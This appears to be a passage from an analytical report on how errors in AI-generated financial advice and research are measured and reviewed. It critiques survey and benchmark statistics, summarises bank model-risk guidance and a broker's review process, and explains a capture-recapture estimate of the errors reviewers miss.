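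Workiva's 26% is firmer evidence than Macabacus' 62%, because it refers to errors that an internal audit had found. But a company that audits its AI output carefully will report more errors than one that never checks, so the companies with the most errors could appear to have the fewest. The audits found these errors only after they had reached the board or the public.

In Dext's survey, specialists find the errors after a client has acted on bad advice. An accountant can recognize a wrong tax treatment in the books, but has to rely on what the client says, or guess, about whether a chatbot suggested it.

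### Who wrote the answers to Saturn's questions

Saturn, which makes AI software for financial advisers, tested the advice AI models give consumers by asking 18 models 121 financial questions, five times each. The answers were wrong 57% of the time on average, and 88% of the time on harder questions, according to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026). Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, says the result raises serious questions about consumers' reliance on these tools.

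That comes to 10,890 answers to only 121 questions, and the average depends on which questions Saturn chose. If half of them were hard, the models got about 26% of the easier ones wrong. The same models would have had a much lower headline error rate on a test with fewer hard questions. To estimate how often consumers get bad answers, Saturn would have needed a random sample of the questions consumers ask.

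The answer key matters at least as much. A question about a tax allowance has an answer in law, and it makes little difference who looks it up. Whether someone should take a lump sum from their pension depends on their health, their other income and how they feel about risk, so a key with one answer would record one adviser's opinion. Markers also have to decide how to mark a correct but incomplete answer. A strict marker would fail it, and an adviser writing the key might expect details that a consumer didn't need. Before relying on the 57%, a reader would want to know who wrote the key, whether other advisers agreed with it, and how much of the 57% was false rather than incomplete.

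The test also doesn't show whether users would have noticed the errors, because Saturn's markers, unlike a consumer with a pension question, knew what answer they were looking for.

### What supervisors ask of reviewers

US bank supervisors have long asked for both expert review and outcome tracking. In 2011 they issued SR 11-7, their guidance on the statistical and financial models that banks use. In April 2026 three agencies replaced it with a shorter set of principles, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

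The new guidance keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective experts. They need the expertise to question a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. A junior analyst who spots a wrong discount rate but can't delay publication would meet only the first condition.

The guidance also describes outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's output with what later happened. It says that when a model relies heavily on expert judgement, this comparison helps to test that judgement. The results therefore provide a later check on the experts, who usually review a model before the bank first uses it.

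Little of this applies directly to AI-written analysis. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls. RiskTemplate's *OCC Bulletin 2011-12 and SR 11-7 Are Officially Rescinded* (2026) says the agencies plan separate guidance for these systems. The current guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

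The guidance doesn't count simple spreadsheet arithmetic as a model, but it does count complex methods that use financial theory to produce an estimate. It could therefore cover a large discounted cash flow valuation that an AI system builds in a spreadsheet, but not the AI system that chose the assumptions.

FINRA requires brokers to have a reasonable basis for the recommendations in their research. This includes a buy rating written by AI, because the broker that publishes it is still making the recommendation. For Calder, someone at the broker would need a view on the 8.5%.

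### How one broker reviews AI-assisted research

The head of financial engineering at a Chinese brokerage described its review process in the article on Founder's note that East Money carried. It has four parts:

1. Analysts form the main views and ratings themselves. AI may not generate investment advice.
2. An analyst checks everything that AI helped to produce, compares data with the original source and gives a reference for each factual statement. The analyst is responsible for the final text.
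3. AI organises public information but makes no predictions. Analysts take financial data directly from professional databases and build the valuation models without AI.
4. The finished note goes through the same internal review as any other.

This process avoids the hardest problem by not allowing AI to supply the forecasts or the discount rate, so human reviewers mostly have to check facts. The process would probably have caught Founder's misdated meeting if the analysts had followed the second step. It doesn't help a firm that wants AI to write the whole Calder note. The brokerage gave no figures for how many errors each step catches.

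The fourth step may also be weaker than it sounds, because reviewers who trust an AI-written passage as they would a colleague's may skip a check it needs.

Tian Lihui, dean of finance at Nankai University, proposed stricter rules in Economic Information Daily. Every policy statement and figure would link to its original source, a person would recheck critical items such as dates, and a log would connect each AI edit to a named employee. A firm could use the log to learn which reviewers miss mistakes and in which kinds of passage, though the log wouldn't prevent them.

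Lozovoy (2026), in *What Broke When We Put AI Into Our Research Process*, also stresses traceable sources and clear rules, and adds that gaps should be visible, which could help with omissions. If an AI system had to list what it looked for and couldn't find, the Calder note might include the line "customer contracts: no end dates found". As with a rubric, though, someone would first have to think to put customer contracts on the list.

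### Errors that nobody reports

All these cases involve errors that somebody recognized, and most of those errors are easy to prove. A newspaper can show that a book doesn't exist or that a meeting took place in 2024, but it couldn't easily run a story saying that a broker used a cost of capital of 8.5% when 10% would have been wiser. So most of the published cases involve false references, which may or may not be the most common mistake AI systems make.

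The cases also leave out errors that reviewers caught before publication, since firms have little reason to announce them. The Deloitte and KPMG cases therefore don't show that internal review usually fails, because the number of false references that reviewers removed is unknown.

A firm can estimate how many errors it misses by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two reviewers read the same notes without consulting each other. If they find a and b errors, with m in common, the estimated total is

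a × b / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 30 errors in 200 notes. A second reviewer finds 24, including 18 (60%) of the first reviewer's 30. If the second reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 in total. Together the two found 36, so both missed about four.

The method assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it. Suppose the notes also contain 20 omissions like the end of the water utility's programme, which neither reviewer would think to look for. The true total is then 60, but the estimate is still 40, because those 20 errors don't affect any of the three numbers in the formula. A third reviewer with similar training wouldn't help much, but one who knew the water industry might find several of the omissions, and the firm would learn that its estimate was too low.
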